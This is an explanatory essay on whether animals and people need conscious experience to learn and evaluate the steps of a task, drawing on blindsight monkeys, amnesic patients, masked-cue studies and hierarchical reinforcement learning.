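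Mason and Lavery found hardly any evidence of operant learning, such as a rat learning to press a lever for food, in animals without a forebrain. Duck embryos without a cerebrum learned to flex their feet to avoid shocks to their wings, but this might have been an adjusted reflex.

In a 1989 experiment by Tomaz and colleagues, rats had to climb onto a platform to escape from a tank of water. Decorticate rats could learn to do this, but decerebrate rats could not.

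This result is compatible with the idea that learning a new action requires conscious experience, but there are simpler explanations. Decerebration removes the striatum, where dopamine helps to train actions, while decorticate rats still have it. A decerebrate rat might fail because it has lost this learning system, whether or not it has also lost conscious experience. Decerebrate animals also produce little varied behaviour spontaneously, so they have few chances to discover the platform.

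The decorticate rats show that a rat can learn to escape in this way without a cortex. Whether they learned without conscious experience depends on whether such experience requires a cortex, which Merker disputes.

### Learning under anaesthetic

Anaesthesia can temporarily remove experience without destroying any part of the brain. Mason and Lavery cite an experiment in which animals learned to avoid a flavour even though they were unconscious when the experimenters made them ill. This is close to learning from an outcome the animal never felt, but the illness may have lasted until the animals woke up and could feel it. Learning to avoid something harmful may also work differently from learning to work for food.

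*The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli* reports an experiment on anaesthetised rats. Researchers flashed a light into the rats' eyes and, one second later, electrically stimulated the midbrain areas that contain dopamine cells, as a reward signal. After 60 pairings, the light produced a new response in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals directly from the eyes. The brain can therefore begin to link a light with a reward signal under anaesthesia, although this part of the experiment measured the brain's response to the light and not the rats' behaviour.

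### Monkeys that learn from cues in a blind field

The superior colliculus is also important in blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process most visual information, may say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet some can point to things there or guess correctly what they are. Researchers have produced a similar condition in monkeys by removing this area on one side of the brain, which affects vision on the opposite side.

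In *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons*, Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues (2017) tested whether two such monkeys could learn what a cue in the blind field predicted. A cue in one position, above or below the centre of the screen, came before a large drop of juice, and a cue in the other position came before a smaller, later drop. After 12 days, the monkeys licked more in anticipation of the large drop, about as much for cues in the blind field as for cues in the normal field. When the researchers switched the positions, the licking gradually switched too.

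Dopamine cells also responded more strongly to the cue for the larger drop. They began to distinguish the cues after about 122 milliseconds in the blind field, compared with 112 in the normal field. Silencing part of the superior colliculus reduced the dopamine responses. It also removed the difference in licking, because one monkey stopped licking in anticipation and another licked for both cues. Reward signals can therefore reach dopamine cells without passing through the primary visual cortex.

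Licking for juice is a response monkeys already have. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) gave two monkeys the harder task of finding an unmarked area on a blank screen by moving their eyes. When a monkey's gaze settled in the area, a rectangle appeared at the edge of the screen, and juice followed two seconds later. The monkeys had already learned that the rectangle meant juice. Once they had learned where the area was, the researchers moved it.

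In 12 of the 15 sessions analysed with the rectangle in the blind field, the monkeys found the area significantly faster later in the session. The researchers also ran four blocks of trials without the rectangle, though finding the area still brought juice. The monkeys did not improve in any of these blocks, but they began to learn when the rectangle returned. The delayed juice was therefore not enough to produce learning, and the rectangle itself must have reinforced the eye movements.

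The monkeys rarely learned to look straight from the starting point to the hidden area. They usually looked somewhere nearby first and then made much the same final eye movement each time. We would expect this if the rectangle strengthened whatever the monkey had done just before it appeared, as in Thorndike's law of effect.

Kato and colleagues judged whether the monkeys were aware of the rectangle by what the animals did after it appeared. When it appeared in the normal field, the monkeys stopped searching and looked elsewhere. When it appeared in the blind field, they kept looking in and around the hidden area, as if they did not know they had found it.

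The measure is ingenious, but the researchers acknowledge that the monkeys may have been unsure about the rectangle rather than unaware of it. In earlier tests, monkeys with this damage were worse at reporting whether a target had appeared than at choosing where it was. That is similar to what people with blindsight report, but it does not rule out faint awareness. The sample was also small, and the 15 sessions were among 32 with the rectangle in the blind field.

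People in the masked-cue studies failed to learn either because they were unaware of the cues or because the signals were too weak. The monkeys in these experiments learned from bright cues over long training, although their awareness of the cues was at least badly impaired. This makes it more plausible that weak signals caused some of the failures in people, though monkeys and people may differ.

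The hidden rectangle appeared after the monkey's action and signalled success, whereas the masked symbols appeared before people made a choice. The result is therefore closer to reinforcement by an unseen reward. But the rectangle was valuable only because it predicted juice, which the monkeys could taste normally.

### Choices that amnesic patients cannot explain

People with severe amnesia can see the cues and the results but soon forget them. In 2005, Bayley, Frascino and Squire reported on two patients with extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus. Neither could form lasting conscious memories of facts or events. The patients saw eight pairs of objects and had to learn which object in each pair was correct.

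Over many weeks, both patients gradually learned to choose the correct objects. Yet at the start of each session, they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the format of the task. This inflexibility is typical of a habit, although the researchers did not test outcome devaluation.

Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, had concluded earlier that people cannot learn this task by habit. They note that monkeys with damage to the medial temporal lobes learn this kind of task normally. But the amnesic people they tested learned little or nothing, while healthy people learned quickly by deliberately memorising the objects. The two later patients show that some people can learn it by habit, perhaps with enough weeks of practice.

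The 2005 result is good evidence that people can learn to make rewarded choices without being able to remember the rule. It does not show that the patients lacked conscious experience while they were learning. They saw the objects and found out whether each choice was correct. A patient may have thought "it was the blue one" after a choice and forgotten it soon after.

The review *Emotion-based learning* describes a man known as SL, who became profoundly amnesic after a stroke. He played the Iowa gambling task in three successive weeks and did about as well as healthy people, although he could not recall anything about the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Not all amnesic patients do so well, according to the review.

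The experimenters changed the pattern of wins and losses between SL's sessions, so what he had learned the week before was of limited use. While he played, he had to work out the new pattern and may have had conscious hunches about the decks. We can infer little about what he knew during the game from the fact that he later forgot it.

Learning that lasts from one session to the next is more informative. If a patient chooses correctly on the first trial of a new session, before receiving any feedback, a hunch formed in that session cannot explain the choice. An experimenter could then ask why the patient picked the object and how sure they felt. To find out whether the patient noticed the rule during learning, the experimenter would have to ask immediately after each result, before the patient forgets.

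## Do the steps within a task need conscious evaluation?

A rat has to cross the chamber before it can press the lever for a food pellet, and crossing the chamber brings no reward by itself. The rat might evaluate each step as it goes, or it might evaluate only the pellet and carry out the steps automatically. If it evaluates the steps, it might feel that they are going well or badly, or its brain might only compute a number like those in the learning equations.

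### Treating the walk as one action

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a learner can choose a whole sub-task as if it were a single action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such a unit an option and define it by where it can start, how to choose actions while it lasts, and when it stops. Their example is opening a door. This option can start only where there is a door, involves reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open.

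The rat's walk can start anywhere in the chamber and ends at the lever. But food comes too late for the rat to learn which moves brought it closer to the lever. The usual solution, which Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) explain in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, is an internal reward for reaching the end of the sub-task. This "pseudo-reward" trains only the moves within the sub-task, while the final outcome trains the choice of whether to start it.

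Suppose the rat makes two moves, from the food tray to the middle of the chamber and from there to the lever. Reaching the lever gives an internal reward of 1, and pressing it gives a pellet worth 4. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and delay does not matter. The rat keeps two sets of values, one predicting the internal reward and the other predicting food:

| After trip | Walk value at the tray | Walk value in the middle | Food value at the tray | Food value at the lever |
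|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 | 3.5 |

On the second trip, for example, the rat reaches the lever and gets the internal reward of 1 when it expected 0.5. The error is 0.5, so the walk value in the middle rises to 0.75. The whole walk also takes the rat from a tray with a food value of 0 to a lever with a food value of 2. The difference is an error of 2, which raises the tray's food value to 1.

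The food value passes from the lever to the tray in one update, however many moves lie between them. If the walk took ten moves, a rat that already knew how to walk to the lever would need two trips before the tray gained any value, while a learner without sub-tasks would need 11.

If the pellet becomes worthless, a rat that plans at the upper level works out that walking and pressing lead to something worth 0, so it stays where it is. The walk values do not change, so the rat still knows how to reach the lever and can walk there again if the lever later delivers water.

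Sub-tasks can also make a learner miss better routes. Botvinick and colleagues simulated agents that had to cross four rooms, then opened a shortcut between two of them. Agents that chose every move separately used the shortcut on 79% of their final trips and averaged 9.73 moves. Agents that had also learned to walk to each doorway never used it and averaged 11.79 moves.

### Prediction errors about a step

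If people learn sub-tasks in this way, their brains should register an error when a step goes better or worse than expected, even if the final outcome has not changed. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) tested this in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* with a game in which people drove a truck to a package and then to a house. The package sometimes jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

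In the researchers' model, being n steps from a goal is worth 0.9ⁿ. Suppose the truck is four steps from the package, and the whole trip to the house takes eight. The package might then jump in one of four ways:

| Steps to the package after the jump | Steps in the whole trip | Error about the delivery | Error about the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
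| 4 | 6 | +0.10 | 0 |

A learner without sub-tasks registers errors only about the delivery, so it should not react to either of the first two jumps. Nine people played while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. When the package jumped further from the truck without lengthening the trip, the voltage over the top of the head was more negative than when neither the distance to the package nor the length of the trip changed. Worse-than-expected rewards produce a similar response.

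Another 30 people played in a brain scanner. The anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that other researchers had linked to disappointing results, became more active the further the package moved from the truck. In a third group, of 14 people, jumps towards the truck increased activity in the right nucleus accumbens but not the left.

People might have found it rewarding to pick up the package, in which case ordinary reward prediction errors would explain these results. To check, the researchers let 22 other people choose which of two packages to deliver. The length of the whole trip strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. People therefore do not seem to have sought the pickup as a reward in itself.

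With the control, the evidence for separate errors about sub-tasks is fairly good, though two of the groups were small. The participants already knew how to play, so the experiment does not show that people learn the steps from these errors. It also does not distinguish the error from a feeling, since everyone saw the package jump and some may have been annoyed when it moved away.

### Sequences without a value for each step

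With enough practice, an animal may not need to value each step. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that actions that often occur together join into a sequence, which the animal then chooses as a unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* illustrates this with tying shoelaces. A person decides to tie their shoes, and the movements follow without a separate decision about each loop.

Turner, Svegborn and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, trained rats to poke their noses into five holes from left to right to earn a sugar pellet, with no lights to guide them. After 10 or 20 sessions, the rats poked less after filling up on sugar pellets than after filling up on grain pellets. The sequence as a whole was still goal-directed, although its first four steps never brought food immediately.

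Half of the 24 rats then moved to a stricter version, in which any mistake led to a five-second pause and a return to the first hole. The others could still correct a mistake and carry on, and these rats remained goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewards. The rats on the strict version no longer poked significantly less when they were full of sugar pellets.

It is less certain that the strict version created a habit. The difference between the two kinds of pellet narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and the main change was that the rats poked less when they did want the sugar. They also gave up so quickly without food that the researchers had to count single pokes instead of complete sequences. But the other rats are good evidence that an animal can practise a sequence many times and still choose it for its outcome.

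In further experiments with the strict version, damage to the dorsomedial striatum made rats learn the sequence faster, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum slowed them down. Earlier experiments had linked the first region to goal-directed action and the second to habit. Turner and colleagues conclude that the two systems compete, so the goal-directed system can interfere with a routine.

People also seem to use planning to choose whole sequences of actions, which can look like model-free learning in the usual two-step task. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman replaced wins with scores from −5 to 5. They argue that people then remember what each final place is currently worth, so planned sequences no longer look like model-free choices. In two experiments, they found evidence of both planned sequences and stored values for single actions, so sequences explain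 some but not all of the behaviour that looks model-free.

A step that has no value of its own can still depend on what the animal perceives. In Sutton and colleagues' options, each action depends on the current situation, so a rat could steer around an obstacle without evaluating each footstep. A fixed sequence depends less on what happens along the way. In both cases, the rat can use the pellet's current value to decide whether to start a routine. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* traces a similar idea to the psychologist William James, who thought that people deliberate only now and then, mainly to choose and start habitual actions.

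### Working for money without seeing it

An incentive that people do not notice might still change how they carry out the steps of a familiar task, if those steps do not need conscious evaluation. Pessiglione (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, tested this by asking people to squeeze a handgrip for money. Each trial began with a picture of a pound or a penny, shown between two masking images. The harder people squeezed, the more of the coin's value they kept.

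The coin appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. People almost always reported seeing it at 100 milliseconds and almost never at the two shorter durations. Yet they squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, pounds also made them sweat more and produced more activity in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain involved in motivation.

Afterwards, people had to say which coin they had been shown, guessing if necessary. In the conditions where a person did no better than chance, grip force was still higher for pounds. But as in other masking experiments, some people who scored at chance may have glimpsed a few coins.

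Participants already knew that coins were at stake and that squeezing harder earned more. The hidden coin therefore changed how hard they squeezed but did not teach them a new action. They could also see the final outcome, because a running total on the screen showed what they had won.

Later results are mixed. Bijleveld and Custers (2014), in *Distinct neural responses to conscious versus unconscious monetary reward cues*, found that hidden rewards improved performance as much as visible ones, but only visible ones increased activity in the ventral striatum. This fits poorly with Pessiglione's conclusion that visible and hidden money motivate people through the same brain region. *No Evidence for Unconscious Reward Priming Effects on Performance*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, tried to rule out awareness on each trial and found no benefit from hidden rewards.

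Drug experiments come closer to hiding the outcome itself. In 1991, Lamb and colleagues reported on five volunteers with a history of heroin use who could work for injections. Most kept working for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect from it, but they did not keep working for a placebo. Like the cocaine users Berridge describes, they had used this kind of drug before, so the result does not show how people first learn to work for it. They may also have felt something too slight or vague for the questionnaires to detect.

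### "Wanting" and "liking" without feeling

Berridge uses "wanting" for the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour and "liking" for the immediate positive reaction to it. The two depend on partly different brain systems. Dopamine is important for "wanting". Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, notes that changing dopamine has little effect on the facial reactions that researchers use to measure "liking" in animals, whereas opioids do affect them.

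Berridge and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman argue that even "liking" can occur without any feeling in people (Berridge and Winkielman (2003), *What is an unconscious emotion*). Their best-known evidence comes from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005)). In this study, 39 students reported how thirsty they were, then judged whether eight neutral faces were male or female. A happy, angry or neutral face appeared for 16 milliseconds before each one. The students then poured themselves a fruit-flavoured drink.

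According to the statistical model, a thirsty student would drink 12 millilitres after angry faces, 29 after neutral ones and 46 after happy ones. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty. Students gave similar ratings of how pleasant they felt whichever faces they had been shown, even when asked immediately afterwards. They also picked out the hidden faces no better than chance.

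In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of a drink. Thirsty students who rated it immediately would pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. The faces had no reliable effect on answers to 20 questions about mood.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks people in such experiments do feel something but, not knowing where the feeling came from, take it to be a fact about the drink (*Affective realism*, a web note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*). Winkielman and colleagues can reply that they asked people only how they felt, not why. In the first experiment, thirsty students even rated their mood slightly higher after angry faces than after happy ones, though this could easily have been chance.

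That reply is reasonable, but the experiments were too small to rule out a slight change in feeling. The result is better evidence for unfelt "wanting" than for unfelt "liking", because in the second experiment the faces changed how much students wanted to drink and how much they would pay, but not how delicious they said the drink was. The students also already knew how to pour a drink and tasted it normally, so the hidden faces changed how much they valued the outcome of a familiar action but did not teach them a new action.

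Dayan suggests a use for "liking" that does not depend on whether anyone feels it. Eating is itself only a step towards being nourished, and "liking" would provide an early guess at the food's worth, as taste does in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Dayan adds this guess, φ, to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Suppose a sweet taste raises φ from 0 to 1. The animal gets an immediate positive error of 1, which strengthens whatever led to the food. If the food turns out to be worth 1 when digested, φ falls back to 0, and this fall cancels out the reward of 1. If the food contained no nutrients, the fall in φ produces an error of −1. After enough meals, the learned value corrects for the misleading taste.

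If a rat got a plain bonus every time it reached the lever, it could step back and forth collecting bonuses and never press. Dayan's formula also prevents this, because stepping away subtracts exactly what arriving added. Hierarchical learning prevents it by keeping the internal reward out of the values used to choose which sub-task to start. Dayan's simulations show that "liking" could play this role as a number, but they do not test whether it does so in animals or whether people have to feel it.

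### Feeling as the source of an outcome's value

Anthony Dickinson and Balleine give felt pleasure a larger role. In their view, a planning rat eats the pellet while hungry, enjoys it, and later uses the memory of that enjoyment to decide whether to press the lever. The rat doesn't need to enjoy the steps themselves, because their value depends on the outcome they lead to.

Their best evidence is that rats often have to eat a food in a new state of hunger before they change how hard they work for it. They added to this evidence in a 1995 experiment with Garner. They made rats ill after the rats had earned two foods, then let them taste one food again after a dose of ondansetron, which reduces nausea, and the other without the drug. The rats later worked harder for the food they had tasted again with the drug. To stop wanting a food, the rats evidently had to react badly to it as well as know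 that it had come before illness.

The reaction might not be conscious, however. Ondansetron blocks signals from the gut as well as nausea, so an unfelt signal of sickness would explain the result equally well. Dickinson and Balleine can reply that the body's needs and a plan are very different kinds of information, and something has to connect them. Feelings are a natural candidate, since people report that food tastes better when they are hungry. This makes their theory plausible, but to support it over an unconscious alternative, they would need a case in which the bodily signal was present, the feeling was absent, and the animal failed to learn what the food was worth.

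Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment is also a difficulty for Dickinson and Balleine's view. Rats that were short of sodium approached a cue for salt, although they had never tasted salt in that state. Dickinson and Balleine can answer that approaching a cue is not a goal-directed action.

### Consciousness and flexible behaviour

Other theorists connect consciousness with flexibility instead of pleasure. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that an animal is conscious if it is capable of what they call unlimited associative learning. Such an animal can learn about new combinations of features, combine actions in new ways, connect events separated in time, and build on what it has already learned. A rat that learns to value an unfamiliar lever and then learns a new route to reach it shows several of these abilities.

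People largely fail to learn which action to take from masked cues but learn easily from visible ones, which supports their view. However, unconscious subjects can manage some of the abilities on the list. Mason and Lavery report that animals without a forebrain, severed spinal cords and unaware people between them show Pavlovian learning, including some learning across a gap in time. Ginsburg and Jablonka reply that no single ability is a sign of consciousness, only all of them together. That is a fair answer to the examples so far, but it means only a test of the whole set could refute their view.

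Global workspace theorists, such as Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene, hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. On this view, a practised step can run within one system, but combining steps in a new way requires the shared workspace. In an experiment Sackur and Dehaene published in 2009, people had to add 2 to a digit or subtract 2 from it, and then say whether the result was more than 5. When the digits were masked, people could do the arithmetic or the comparison alone better than chance, but they could not use the result of the arithmetic in the comparison.

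A masked digit might produce a signal strong enough for one operation but too weak for two, so the second could fail because of the weak signal rather than a lack of consciousness. Workspace theorists would answer that part of becoming conscious is a signal growing strong enough to spread and last. But this makes consciousness hard to separate from signal strength in any masking experiment. It also leaves open whether sharing information is the same as having an experience, as many of these theorists believe.

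Neither theory includes much about whether a step has to feel good. Mason and Lavery point out that one kind of experience can be missing while others remain, since some people who cannot feel pain still see and hear normally. An animal might therefore need to see the lever consciously to plan a new route to it, without needing to feel anything about how well the walk is going.

### Learning, performing, valuing and repairing

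The claim that rats need consciousness to walk to a lever and press it for food could mean that they need it to learn a step, to perform the step, to value the final goal, or to repair the sequence when it fails. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others.

The blindsight experiment by Kato and colleagues is the most relevant to whether learning a step needs conscious evaluation. The rectangle that reinforced the monkeys' eye movements came before the juice, so it marked the end of a sub-task. If the monkeys really did not see the rectangle, they cannot have judged it good by looking at it, though they may have had a vague sense that something had gone well. Learning in a severed spinal cord is less relevant because it only adjusts a reflex.

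Performing a practised step is least likely to need conscious evaluation. People can tie their shoes while thinking about something else. But practised steps may still need conscious perception. In the habit experiment by Höhmann and colleagues, people practised responding to symbols until the responses felt automatic, yet they did not respond when the symbols were masked.

Dickinson and Balleine disagree most directly with Berridge and Winkielman about the value of the final goal. The experiments with hidden faces and low doses of morphine suggest that something people do not report feeling can change how much they want an outcome. But neither experiment tested whether people would use an unfelt change in value to choose between two actions with different outcomes. Researchers could test this by changing the value of one outcome, checking that people felt no difference, and seeing which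 action they chose before they tried either outcome again.

Repair involves detecting that something has gone wrong and then finding another way to the goal. Detection does not always require awareness. In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some of skilled typists' mistakes and added mistakes to words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to believe that they had made the added mistakes and had typed the corrected words correctly. Yet their fingers slowed after their real mistakes and not after the added ones.

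Finding another way is harder, because the animal may have to put steps together in an order it has never used. Turner and colleagues' rats did not have to do this when they skipped a hole, since they could just go back to it. If the workspace theorists are right, consciousness matters most for new combinations of steps. An experimenter could block a practised step without people noticing, and see whether they found a new route before they could say that anything had changed.
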